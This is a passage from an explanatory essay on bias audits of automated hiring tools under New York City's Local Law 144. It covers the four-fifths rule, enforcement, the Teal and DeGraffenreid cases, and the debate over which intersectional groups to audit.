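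Chance probably explains part of this pattern. Suppose an unbiased tool selects half of all applicants, and each of the 14 combined categories has 50 people. The highest and lowest selection rates would typically differ by about 24 points, so the lowest rate divided by the highest would be about 0.6. If the same 700 people were instead split into 350 women and 350 men, that ratio would typically be about 0.94. A ratio below 0.8 between the sexes is therefore much stronger evidence of bias than a ratio below 0.8 among the combined categories.

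The 2% exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official formula. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used as the comparison in the denominator.

Missing data were a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Under the extreme assumption that all of them belonged to whichever group the auditor was measuring, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same demographic mix as the rest. DCWP's first example loses more data than necessary because it drops all 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown from all three tables, even if the other attribute is known.

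Few employers have published audits. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or using a tool the law doesn't cover, which is the problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

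Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 for the same companies. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

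DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### The federal guidelines

The 0.8 level comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect that the employer has to justify. The test is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if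 it is based on only a few people.

The Guidelines also have a 2% provision, and *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the city's exclusion as consistent with it, but the two percentages are calculated from different populations. The Guidelines call for a yearly check on every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce, and the agencies' official questions and answers of 1979 add groups above 2% of the applicants. A group that is 5% of the labour force but only 1% of the applicants stays on the federal list, but a New York auditor may leave out its ratio. Such a group deserves attention because something may be discouraging its members from applying.

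The federal rules on combined groups are much weaker than the city's. One official question is whether an employer should compare men with women and Black with white applicants, or compare all four combinations of sex and race. The agencies answered that employers should compare the sexes with each other and the racial and ethnic groups with each other, but have no obligation to compare subgroups. They reasoned that a neutral, objective procedure without adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. They added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

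The agencies thus inferred fairness to subgroups from fairness to marginal groups, an inference that the example from Kearns and colleagues shows to be invalid. The word "unlikely" allows exceptions, and DeepSeek R1 appears to be one. In the hiring test by Anzenberg and colleagues, it fell below the four-fifths threshold only when they combined gender and race.

The future of the Guidelines is now in doubt. They interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Under its *disparate-impact* provisions, an employer can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they disregard the employer's likely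 intent and push employers to make decisions based on race. The Office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion was issued. In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are presumably the Uniform Guidelines.

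Another federal proposal could affect New York's audits more directly. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). DCWP's rule defines its categories as those that employers must report on that form. If that requirement ends, the city may need to write its own list.

### Whether women as a whole have a claim

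Suppose women sue the employer in the 1,000-applicant example, and the employer replies that every subgroup it checked had a gap of zero. In a disparate-impact case, the women must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Because sex is listed separately, they can point to women's lower selection rate, and the wording doesn't require them to show the same disparity within each ethnic group.

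The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for certain supervisor jobs to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), and of the 259 white candidates, 206 passed (80%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%), so the process as a whole favoured Black candidates. Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the state argued that it was not liable because the overall result, or "bottom line", was fair.

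The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so an employer can't make up for a discriminatory test by treating other members of the same group well. The dissenting justices replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the result for the group should count as a defence.

*Teal* was about the steps of a hiring process, so extending it to overlapping groups is an inference. It supports the women's case to the extent that a good result on one measure doesn't excuse a bad result on another. The Court's reasoning also supports auditing subgroups. If gains for some Black candidates can't offset losses for others, it is hard to see why gains for Black men should offset losses for Black women.

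An earlier court had refused to consider such a subgroup. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's policy of laying off the most recently hired workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and the layoffs removed those it had hired since 1970. A federal district court in Missouri held that the women could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination but not over a combination of the two. The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women for years. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim in another lawsuit against the company.

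The court worried that combined claims would create new protected classes by "permutation and combination", and the list of conjunctions does grow that way. In effect, the court limited the list to first-order groups, whose averages hid the disparity between Black women and everyone else. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in 1989 in the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". By then the case was already weak authority, because the appeals court had upheld the outcome in 1977 without fully endorsing the reasoning on combined claims. In 1980 another appeals court, in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly.

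The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 explicitly defines pay discrimination to include discrimination based on sex together with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

However, the directive states that this definition doesn't require employers to collect data on any ground except sex. Larger employers must report pay gaps only between women and men, overall and within categories of workers. A disabled woman can therefore bring a combined claim, but her employer's report won't show whether disabled women earn less. New York's law, by contrast, requires figures for combined groups but attaches no liability to them.

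### Which groups deserve a place on the list

Lawmakers and auditors still have to decide which groups to include, and they can't do that by arithmetic. Kim and colleagues argue that the public is unlikely to accept a model that disadvantages women as a whole, whatever its results for the subgroups. Few people would object on behalf of a group made up of Black women and white men, although Kim and colleagues' definition allows that group too.

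Public acceptability is a good reason to include a group in an audit but a poor reason to leave one out, because people object to unfairness towards groups they already recognise. In 1976 a federal court didn't recognise Black women as a group with a claim of their own, and an audit list based on the same view would have left that group off.

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that any definition of fairness based on equal rates across subgroups faces a dilemma. The auditor must either keep adding attributes, which splits people into ever smaller groups with no natural end, or stop at an arbitrary set of groups, which can hide unfairness to those left out.

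Adding five age bands and disability status to the 14 combined categories in New York's rule would make 140 categories. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. At most 50 non-overlapping categories can each hold 2%, so the auditor could leave out the ratios for at least 90 of the 140, however many people applied.

Kong also objects that these definitions focus on combinations of attributes, whereas intersectionality is about combinations of oppression, such as racism and sexism. This suggests a less arbitrary place to stop adding groups. Women belong on the list because sexism affects them, and Black women belong there because racism and sexism together can harm them in ways that neither does alone. There is no comparable reason to list {Black women, white men}. An auditor using this approach needs evidence about how a society treats different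 groups, which the audit data can't supply, and people will disagree about that evidence. Kong would still consider the audit insufficient, because in her view fairness involves more than how a system distributes outcomes.

Himmelreich and colleagues treat the small size of intersectional groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. When there are too few data to show whether a model is fair to a group, someone has to bear the risk of a mistake. New York's 2% exclusion puts more of that risk on small groups, which in the published audits were often Indigenous applicants. This is hard to reconcile with Himmelreich and colleagues' condition that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. The requirement to publish the excluded group's numbers weakens this objection only if somebody reads them.

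The Office of Legal Counsel argues in its opinion that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group, so the threat of liability pushes employers to adjust results by race. The opinion is about liability in general, but its argument becomes stronger as the list of audited groups grows, because even a fair tool will usually have a low ratio for some small group. If a city added a pass mark to Local Law 144, it could reduce this pressure by failing a tool only when a low ratio is also statistically significant. This rule would weaken the comparison of women with men only slightly, since both groups are usually large.
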